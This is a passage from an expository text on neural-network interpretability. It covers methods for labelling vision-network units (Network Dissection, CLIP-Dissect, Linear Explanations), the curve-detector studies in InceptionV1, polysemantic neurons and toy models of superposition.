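To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online workers the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study. The table covers the units for which workers accepted a human-written description. The breakdown by type comes from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project.

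| Layer | Units people could interpret | Colour or texture | Object, part or scene | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

The few remaining units respond to materials. Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects the later ones, although the training labels named only places. The automatic labels also fit best in the last layer. Even there, at most about 138 of the 256 units (71% of 194), or a little over half, had both a meaning that people could recognise and an automatic label that fitted it.

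In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a similar progression in VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28, 25, 9 and 8. These are counts of distinct concepts, and several units often match the same one.

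The labels also depend on what the network learned to do. A network that had learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because it never received colour as an input. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network to recognise places, a unit that had responded to white dogs began responding to waterfalls.

### Mixing the units together

A unit can have a good label without being special. One can also examine weighted sums of a layer's units, which correspond to other directions in the space of its activations. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random combinations of high-level units were just as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, the choice to describe single units would be arbitrary.

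Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. With only two units, a lamp unit L and a snow unit S, a rotation could produce

A = 0.6L + 0.8S

B = −0.8L + 0.6S

Each new unit mixes lamps and snow, but no information is lost, because 0.6A − 0.8B equals L exactly. In the experiment, each new unit was a random mixture of all 256 old ones. As with a rotated residual stream, if the later weights are adjusted to match, the classifier gives the same answers and so has the same accuracy.

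The full rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated units without being given the inverse rotation. After they retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

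Single units match nameable concepts much better than random mixtures of units do. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the rotated network is just as accurate. This is a good reason to start with single units. But the experiment tested only random mixtures, and a carefully chosen one might still match a concept better than any single unit does.

A change in training can also weaken the alignment between units and concepts. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of concepts its units matched. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its representation during training, so that fewer concepts line up with individual units.

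### Removing units

A unit can match a concept without the network using it. One test, called ablation, is to force the unit's output to zero and see what gets worse. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy for some classes. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues measured these losses for all 365 scene classes that VGG-16 had learned, without retraining the network after removing units.

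The four units in the last convolutional layer whose removal most reduced the network's ability to recognise the class "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The next table shows how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, and how well it did on all classes, after more units were removed.

| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
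|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing 20 of the network's 512 units left it barely able to recognise ski resorts, but it recognised other scenes almost as well as before. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

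This is strong evidence that a few units carry most of the information about each class, but weaker evidence for the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy and looked up their labels afterwards. Snow and mountains make obvious sense for a ski resort, but one could probably have explained "sky" or "fence" too. They also found that units important to many classes matched their concepts more closely than units important to one class or none, which supports the labels more systematically.

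The same paper has a better test of the labels, on a network that generates pictures of churches. The researchers started from the label and chose the 20 units whose masks best matched the trees in the generated pictures. Removing these units cut tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, and the network drew the walls that the trees had hidden. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also be involved in drawing trees. Turning on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky.

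### Logical combinations

A list of single concepts can't describe a unit that responds to several things, or to something not on the list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore allowed labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many such formulas to try, so their program kept the ten best single concepts for each unit, extended each with one more concept, kept the ten best results, and so on.

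On the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, since the search for longer formulas also includes the shorter ones. The individual cases are more informative. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula scored 0.17. It combined pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields, so the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

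Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 random units. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that 31% of the units were polysemantic. This is hard to judge from the formulas. For example, the pictures show that one unit responds to vertical rails, but Broden has no label for these, so the unit's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which seems to describe unrelated things. With a different list of concepts, the share of polysemantic units might well change.

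The step-by-step search for these formulas may miss the best one, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out, and an exhaustive search in this setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The formulas also still need labelled regions. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a model rather than a person draws these regions, so a user can add concepts to the list.

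### Descriptions in free text

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) did away with the list. Its method, MILAN, learned to describe units from people's descriptions. The researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks and showed three people the 15 images that most excited each unit, with the active regions highlighted. Each person described what the regions had in common. Two models trained on the resulting 60,000 descriptions then score any new description d of a set of regions E:

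score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions with d. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.2, penalises descriptions that people would give to many units. Without this penalty, the method would favour vague phrases.

MILAN can produce descriptions such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which no list of objects would contain. On four networks left out of its training, its descriptions matched people's more closely than Network Dissection's labels did (0.31 to 0.38 on a text similarity scale, compared with 0.21 to 0.25). It also made some strange mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. The people who wrote the reference descriptions saw only 15 images per unit, so a high score means that MILAN describes the top images as a person would, which may not be a good description of the unit.

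Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided collecting descriptions at all. They relied on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which can measure how well any piece of text fits any image. The method has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well each word on a list fits each image in a collection.
2. Record the neuron's activation on the same images.
3. Choose the word whose scores best match the activations.

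The images need no labels, and the list can contain any concepts. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words and could label five layers of a large network in four minutes.

One test of CLIP-Dissect used neurons in a scene classifier's output layer, where the right answer is the name of the class. Given the same images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of these neurons and Network Dissection for 44%. Hidden neurons should be harder to label, because training forces only output neurons to match named classes. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, people judged the descriptions a good match 65.5% of the time on average.

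A third method, Describe-and-Dissect, comes from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). It writes captions for the neuron's top images, has a language model summarise them into several candidate descriptions, generates new pictures from each candidate, and keeps the one whose pictures excite the neuron most. The later study of macaque neurons by Lad and colleagues also required a description to produce images that excite the neuron.

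### The rest of the activation range

All of these methods concentrate on the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much that leaves out. They set each neuron of ResNet-50, an object classifier, to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

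| Images, by activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 15 has about nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are so few that together they account for almost none of what the neuron does. This matters because weaker activations sometimes have a different cause from strong ones. For example, neuron 136 in one of the last layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals.

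La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco had already tried to cover more of the range. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), they split a unit's activations into several bands and found a logical formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This is a prediction of the activation itself:

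s(x) = 3 · P(dog | x) + 2 · P(cat | x)

An image that certainly shows a dog and has a 50% chance of also showing a cat gets a prediction of 4. SigLIP, a CLIP-like model, estimates the probabilities. The method fits the weights on images from the whole range of activations. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops early if another concept doesn't improve the prediction enough. Because the description predicts a number for every image, one can test it on images not used in the fitting.

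### Which descriptions are best?

In most earlier studies with human raters, the raters judged whether a description fitted the images that activated a neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this test can't expose a description that is too broad. Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs includes ten of dogs, and a neuron fires equally on those ten and on nothing else. "Dog" and "animal" both fit all ten. But if 200 of the photographs show animals, "animal" wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire on the other 190. The correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept is 1 for "dog" but only 0.20 for "animal".

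The final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), used this correlation to compare descriptions of 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Online workers saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. Labelling all 50,000 images this way would have cost about $600 per description. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost to $2.16 by choosing 180 images per neuron, favouring those likely to affect the correlation most, and reweighting the answers to correct for that choice.

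The workers were also wrong about 23% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a worker with that error rate would wrongly select about 11,500 images without it. The study therefore collected three answers per image and combined them with SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present.

Five methods went on to the human study after a first round that used SigLIP instead of workers. Two are new here. INVERT picks a name from the dataset's own classes, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can inspect, edit and generate images before it writes a description. Each method could use only one concept or phrase per neuron, and the scores are average correlations.

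| Method | SigLIP, ResNet-50 | SigLIP, transformer | Workers, ResNet-50 | Workers, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | not tested | not tested |
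| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

Linear Explanations did best on both networks, probably because it was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. The two methods built on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think that these two methods produce descriptions that are too specific, because they use only the images that activate a neuron most, and that the descriptions vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

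I would be cautious about the size of Linear Explanations' lead, because it gets its concept scores from SigLIP, which the researchers also used to help interpret the workers' answers. When they left SigLIP's estimates out of that step, Linear Explanations still had the highest average on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant. Network Dissection ranked low partly because of the choice of networks, since Broden lacks the animal species that object classifiers learn to tell apart. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect ran on language models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

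Even the best method averaged only about 0.2, roughly what "animal" scored for the imaginary dog neuron. Longer descriptions help. With an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron, Linear Explanations reached 0.377 on ResNet-50 in the SigLIP test. Some neurons are much easier to describe than others. One neuron in the transformer seems to fire only for ibex and mountain goats, and its description scored above 0.5. None of the ResNet-50 neurons came close to a very high score, and one fires for both trains and invertebrates.

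## Curve detectors: a case where responses and weights give the same answer

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying the ten neurons they describe in *Curve Detectors*, whereas automatic methods such as CLIP-Dissect can label whole layers of neurons in minutes. All ten neurons are in 3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, and each fires where the image contains a curve facing a particular way.

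The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, chose these neurons because the field disagreed about what neurons respond to. Many researchers assumed that neurons respond to properties people can name. Others suspected that such neurons respond to textures, or to something else that tends to accompany the named property. Curves were a good test case because they are easy to draw and only modestly more complex than edges, which both sides accept that neurons detect. Layer 3b is also close enough to the input that every connection can be traced back to the pixels.

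Cammarata and colleagues split the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the unit fire, not something that often appears with curves.
- Generality: the unit responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the unit has no unrelated second function.
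- Family: the units detect the same shape at different orientations and together cover all orientations.

### Photographs from the whole range

Activation maximization produced a curve every time, even when the score rewarded differences between the images. That technique had shown that a supposed dog's-head neuron responded mainly to fur. A unit that responded about equally to curves and to something else would probably have failed this test. But constructed images show only what activates a unit most strongly, and Cammarata and colleagues note that a unit could still respond weakly to a second kind of input.

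The researchers therefore looked at images from the full range of activations, concentrating on one unit, 3b:379. Its activation before ReLU averages about −200, and it fires on 11% of images. Above zero, the number of images falls exponentially as the activation rises.

| Total before ReLU | What the photographs show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the constructed image |
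| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, and some curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

The ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals would have failed this test. The weaker responses of 3b:379 are to worse versions of the same shape.

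Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. The unit's total is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, 3a, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives the contribution of that 3a unit at that position. To find out which part of each photograph mattered, the researchers calculated these contributions and constructed an image that excites the 3a units with the largest ones, positive or negative. The resulting images showed curves, including those for the clock photographs.

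Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of photographs from each band of 100 activation units, and he labelled each one "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" or "opposing curve". The labels matched different parts of the activation range well, but many photographs without a visible curve still excited the unit. The contribution pictures showed faint curves in many of these, and the researchers suggest that the unit is better than a person at detecting them. After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell which faint curves were real. The researchers may be right, but the units that contribute most are themselves mostly curve and line detectors, so a picture made from them might look curved even if the photograph contains no curve.

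Sampling equally from each band also makes strong activations look much more common than they are. In the full dataset, they are too rare to be visible on a plot of frequencies, and most curves seem to fall where the unit fires weakly or not at all, partly because of labelling errors. Cammarata and colleagues argue that frequency is the wrong measure, and multiply each activation by its probability instead. If a unit outputs 10 on 10% of images and 400 on 0.5%, the weak responses add 1 to its average output and the strong ones add 2, so the strong responses account for two thirds of the average despite being rare.

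By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The researchers consider this consistent with a real curve detector and attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. But 45% is a lot to explain that way, and this explanation is the weakest part of their case for purity.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's activation against one property of its input. Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that excited one of the units, rotated them, and recorded the activations of the whole family. Each unit's tuning curve is bell-shaped around the orientation that excites it most, and as one unit stops firing, the next one starts. Rotating the photographs would have made little difference if the units responded to a colour or texture that often accompanies curves. And if they detected ten unrelated things,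 the next unit wouldn't have started firing as the previous one stopped.

It is hard to change the radius of a curve in a photograph, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied the orientation and radius. Some of these simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. This is good evidence that the curve itself causes the response, because the drawings don't include the objects that curves belong to in photographs, such as clocks. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, as expected if the unit detects curves in general.

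The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and even responded somewhat to a straight edge in the right orientation. So they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded weakly when one of the lines ran along the edge of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle looked most like that curve. When the researchers rounded off the corner in steps, the response grew at each one.

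Drawings can mislead too. Photographs show that unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Tested only with drawn curves, it looks like an upward-facing curve detector that also responds, for no clear reason, at two other angles.

The drawings also showed that the curve detectors are fragile. Barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change a unit's activation by several standard deviations. The description therefore predicts the general pattern of responses better than it predicts the response to any one picture.

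The family claim also needs some qualification, because the ten units leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover. Other units in the layer that respond to curves at two different orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a long learned list, and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. It also found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret help represent interpretable features.

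### How the weights became readable

All these tests describe the units by the inputs they respond to. Researchers rarely examine the weights beyond a network's first layer, as *Visualizing Weights* points out, but here the neurons that feed into each curve detector had already been named. Line detectors and simpler curve detectors in layer 3a supply most of the input to the curve detectors in 3b.

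Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined the weights from an early curve detector to a full one with the same orientation. There are 25 of them, one for each position in a 5 × 5 grid. The large positive weights form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The full detector therefore looks for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. A simplified version for an arch might look like this, with zeros in the other two rows:

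| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the early detector outputs 1 at the five positions along the arch, the total is 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11. If it outputs 1 at five positions in a straight line along row 3, the total is 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 1. A reader who didn't know what the early detector responds to would see the same arch of numbers, but wouldn't know what the later unit was adding up.

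The other connections follow the same pattern. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve. Those with a similar but not identical orientation often have stronger positive weights on the side of the curve they match better. From one full detector to the next, the whole arrangement of weights rotates with the preferred curve.

These weights also explain some of the responses. The early curve detectors in 3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes, and the detectors in 3b don't have them. Suppose an early arch detector outputs 10 for an arch and 3 for a bowl, and an early bowl detector does the reverse. A full arch detector in 3b gives the early arch detector a weight of 1 and the early bowl detector a weight of −1.

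| Input | Early arch detector | Early bowl detector | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Bowl | 3 | 10 | −7 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the echo. It should also make the total strongly negative for opposite-facing curves, as the photographs showed for 3b:379. The weak responses to angles also make sense, because a straight line along part of the curve supplies some of the pieces that the unit adds up.

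*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) gives an example with more complex units. A unit that responds to dog heads facing right excites another that responds to a dog's head and neck together, but only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. The units' names alone don't show how the network combines them.

The weights also provide evidence about untested inputs. If a curve detector had an important second function, it would probably have sizeable weights from units unrelated to curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of this, although they don't understand the role of many small weights. They also checked the units in later layers that receive input from the curve detectors. These units respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and they use the curve detectors as expected.

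The weights in these grids are approximations. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step with a ReLU, and the researchers ignored the ReLU and multiplied together the weights on either side of it. This approximation can be badly wrong, as it is for the neurons that detect boundaries between fine and smooth textures. For curve detectors, the weights agree with the measured responses, which is a reason to trust the approximation.

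### Building curve detectors by hand

If this account of the weights is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did so in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They set every weight by hand rather than training a network or copying the weights from InceptionV1. Edge filters feed line detectors, line detectors feed early curve detectors, and both line and early curve detectors feed the full curve detectors.

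The handmade network has about 50,000 weights. Nobody had to work out each one separately, because the units in each family are rotated copies of nearly the same design. Rotating one curve detector's weights produces the others, so there is about 50 times less to understand.

The researchers then showed drawn curves to the handmade units and the originals. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade units responded approximately as the originals did. This result shows that the algorithm they read from the weights is enough to detect curves. The test is demanding because a plausible explanation of the weights could leave out an essential step without anyone noticing, but a network built from that explanation wouldn't work.

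Comparing the handmade units with the originals on drawn curves doesn't show that the algorithm is everything the original units compute. Unlike the originals, the handmade units were not robust to changes in colour and texture, so the small weights that nobody understood may contribute to that robustness. The comparison also doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the handmade units replaced its own.

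### How far the example extends

Curve detectors are an unusually favourable case. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* explains that these layers are particularly easy to study because they are close to the input, have few neurons and contain circuits only a few layers deep. One would also expect a vision system to detect curves, and neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) acknowledges. That article examines a less obvious family of units, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues say that all seven of their arguments about curve detectors, four from responses and three from weights, can be adapted to these units, so the approach isn't limited to features that people would have guessed.

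Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, though they describe their evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* provides independent support. It tested single units as a physiologist would test cells, and found that many responded selectively to the curvature of an object's boundary. Their selectivity approached that of well-known example neurons in the macaque's V4.

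The time required is harder to dismiss. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors, but even after months of work on ten neurons they thought a complete investigation would fill a book. They reply that they understood the basics at first glance, and that this is usually possible for other families of neurons too. A first glance probably does reveal a unit's main function, but they spent most of those months checking their first impression, and a quick look would have missed the fragility and the gaps.

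It is also unclear how much a simplified diagram of the weights leaves out. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) takes a diagram from *Zoom In* in which window, wheel and car-body detectors combine into a car detector. It questions what justifies keeping those connections and how much of the car unit's original response they alone would preserve. The paper proposes an automatic method that removes connections and measures how well the remaining ones preserve the unit's responses.

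Reading weights this way also requires each unit to respond to a single feature. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a strong weight from it could carry evidence of either.

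## The unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts: why neurons mix unrelated things

Unit 4e:55, in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, made it the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. The article also examines the curve detectors' weights.

Olah and colleagues argue that the unit responds to three different things rather than to one property they share, because the images they constructed for it show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle common feature. A shared property was possible, since the supposed dog's-head neuron turned out to respond mainly to fur. *Feature Visualization* had already discussed the unit in 2017 and suggested that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. *Interpreting Neural Networks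 through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea that one neuron can respond to unrelated things to a 2016 paper by Anh Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, and notes that neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity.

Some units respond to inputs that look different but are related. InceptionV1 has separate units for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. These units inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to both orientations. "Dog head" is a good label for the later unit. Olah and colleagues therefore call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated things.

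### What a mixed neuron breaks

A single label such as "cat face" is wrong for unit 4e:55. It describes many of the unit's strong responses, but it predicts that the unit won't respond to a photograph of a car. The longer label "cat face OR car front OR cat leg" fixes this, and Mu and Andreas's logical formulas take that form.

Even if a unit's label lists both cat faces and car fronts, a high activation doesn't show which one is present. Suppose a set of photographs includes 100 with cat faces and 150 with car fronts, none with both, and the unit fires equally on those 250 and on no others. The label predicts the activation perfectly, but when the unit fires, the chance that the photograph shows a cat is 100/250, or 40%.

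The network itself can get around this, because later units take input from many neurons at once. If another unit responds only to cars, subtracting its activation from that of the mixed unit leaves the cats:

| Input | Mixed unit P | Car unit C | ReLU(P − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car front | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This makes the weights hard for a person to interpret. Someone who sees the positive weight from P to the later cat unit may think car fronts count as evidence of cats, until they find the negative weight from C. Olah and colleagues point out that if both neurons in a connection have five meanings each, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

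One remedy is to look at what excited the mixed unit. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits polysemantic units in image networks into purer features by identifying the circuits that feed them. If cat faces excite a unit through eye and whisker detectors and cars excite it through wheel detectors, we can tell which was present by checking which detectors were active.

### A car among the dogs

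*Zoom In* also proposes a reason for the mixing. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 contains a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights into the next layer spread the car signal over several units that seemed to be mainly dog detectors, rather than feeding it to another car detector as one would expect.

Olah and colleagues inferred that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate, because the network had a pure car unit and then mixed its signal with others. If cars and dogs had been hard to tell apart, one might expect mixed units from the start. They called this mixing superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear in the same picture.

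This argument conflates three questions: whether a neuron responds to several things, whether those things are related, and whether the network mixed them because it had more features to store than neurons to store them in. The dog-head unit responds to several things, but they are related. A neuron could also respond to unrelated things for reasons other than a shortage of neurons.

### Counting mixed neurons

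The tests Cammarata and colleagues ran on the curve detectors, such as sampling a neuron's whole range of activations, can show whether a neuron responds to several things. The answer also depends on how strong a response must be to count.

Simpler measures can mislead. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated neurons for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, these groups overlapped by more than 60% for the two classes in the IMDB dataset, favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The paper takes this as a high degree of polysemanticity, but two random selections of 30% would overlap by about 30%. Also, a neuron that responds to talk about films would be in both groups and still have only one meaning.

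In language models, a neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts because one word has several senses. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may be responding to the word rather than to two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on polysemanticity overlooked this possibility, and measures how much shared word forms account for the apparent mixing in individual MLP neurons.

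People can find a connection between almost any two things, so it helps to have a criterion for relatedness that doesn't depend on the reader's imagination. One candidate is how later units use the neuron's output. If they treat left-facing and right-facing heads alike but always separate cats from cars, the network is using the two kinds of head as one category, but not cats and cars.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) avoids the problem by using artificial data. If the input features are independent random numbers that never interact, they have no hidden relationship, so a neuron that combines them is clearly polysemantic. The most precise evidence about superposition comes from small networks trained on data like this.

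### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a long list of numbers into a short one and then recover it. Their main model is

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix W turns x into a shorter list h of m numbers. Each column of W is a direction that represents one feature, and h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The network then multiplies h by Wᵀ, which takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a bias b, and applies ReLU to produce x′. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on important features weighted more heavily.

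Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features and drops the others. It does the same with the ReLU when most features are active most of the time. As the features become sparser (more often 0), the ReLU network starts to store more than m of them, which is called superposition.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, h is positive and ReLU(h) recovers it. If only the second is active, ReLU(−h) recovers it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a decoder with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when they are very sparse. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained.

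With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Suppose the five directions have length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72° = 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the rest are 0, then h is (1, 0), and with a bias of −0.31 the network computes the following:

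| Feature | Its direction | Overlap with h | After the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The overlaps with features 2 to 5 are interference, since those features are absent. ReLU removes the negative overlaps and the bias removes the positive ones, but the bias also shrinks feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. Making the directions longer compensates for this. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 comes out as 1 and the others as 0, although a value of 0.5 would come out as only 0.28. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained used the same two adjustments, with only a slight bias.

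The scheme fails when certain pairs of features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, their directions add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is closest to the direction of feature 2. With the table's directions and bias, the output is 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for both features that are present. This failure is tolerable when features are rarely active. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

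The first coordinate of h responds to all five features and the second to four of them. Someone who treated these coordinates as neurons would call both polysemantic and find no single label for either.

### From the toy model to real neurons

But the two coordinates aren't neurons in the sense that matters here. No nonlinearity acts on h, so we can rotate it without changing the network's output, as we can with a transformer's residual stream. The pentagon shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but the claim that real neurons are mixed for this reason needs a further argument.

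Elhage and colleagues knew this, and added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

Features now lined up with individual neurons. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were frequently active, and neurons began to represent several as the features became sparser. However, the added ReLU doesn't help this network, and training bypasses it. If the hidden layer has a bias, for example, training makes the bias positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU has no effect.

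A better test uses a task that requires the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with only 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When features were frequently active, each neuron was used for only one. When features were sparse enough, neurons were used for several features each, and the networks could compute more absolute values than they had neurons, with some error.

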